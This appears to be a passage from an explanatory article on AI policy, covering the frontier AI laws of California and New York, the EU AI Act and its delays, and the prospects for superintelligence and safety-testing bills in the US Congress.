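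California and New York adopted their laws on the most capable AI systems in 2025, so the alarm of 2026 can't have caused them. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stronger bill by State Senator Scott Wiener after much of the industry objected. The next year he signed a narrower one, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

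California's law covers AI systems that escape their developers' control, but it gives the state no general power to stop a release. New York's bill originally went further, but negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul brought the final law, which takes effect in January 2027, close to California's. Both cases fit the pattern of legislators working quietly on measures that cost an industry little.

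Concerns about nearer harms have helped to protect state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the Republican opposition to it, was concerned about children and Tennessee's musicians, but her campaign also preserved the states' freedom to regulate catastrophic risk. This is good evidence for building a coalition around nearer harms, although the campaign stopped a change rather than winning a new law. The dispute over state regulation continues. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* describes federal rules that would override state ones as a key issue dividing the political groups it covers.

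Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 has required developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks to society, including loss of control. In July 2026 the EU postponed other duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

The delay went against public caution about AI. Digi24 reports that the EU had spent most of the previous year trying to catch up in AI, and that it has almost no leading developers apart from France's Mistral. The same amending law banned AI tools for making intimate images of people without their consent. Public anger probably played a larger part in that ban, after users of xAI's Grok had spread such images early in the year, but the ban addresses a more immediate harm than existential risk. In September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der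 Leyen, supported the calls to slow down and invited the leading companies to talks.

### What Congress might pass

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Of all the measures here, it comes closest to what the October 2025 signatories asked for. It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

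Their chances look poor even with Democrats in control. Ending debate on most bills takes 60 of the 100 senators. If Trump vetoed the bill, an override would take two thirds of those voting in each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Many Republicans would therefore have to support a pause that Trump voters favour by only 44% to 40%. Leading the Future needs to persuade far fewer members, because it succeeds if no bill passes.

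The industry's opponents disagree about how much to ask for. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, told Newsweek's audience that he understood "starting with kids" but thought there was too little time for a gradual approach. He wants a federal agency that can evaluate AI systems before companies release them. Persily thinks existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk. Liability law makes companies compensate people after a defective product injures them, which would be impossible after extinction.

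Narrower laws have a better chance of passing. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, promised to regulate chatbots and demand technical standards. Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, has introduced legislation on evaluating AI systems for nuclear-related risks. Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, and Wiener will both bring experience of drafting such rules to the House.

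Required testing would fit public opinion better than a ban. People of both parties want AI under human control, and testing before release doesn't require them to give up the benefits or let China take the lead. But to reduce existential risk, a regulator would also need the power to block the release of systems that fail. Companies would have the most reason to lobby against that power, and few voters would notice if it were dropped from a bill.
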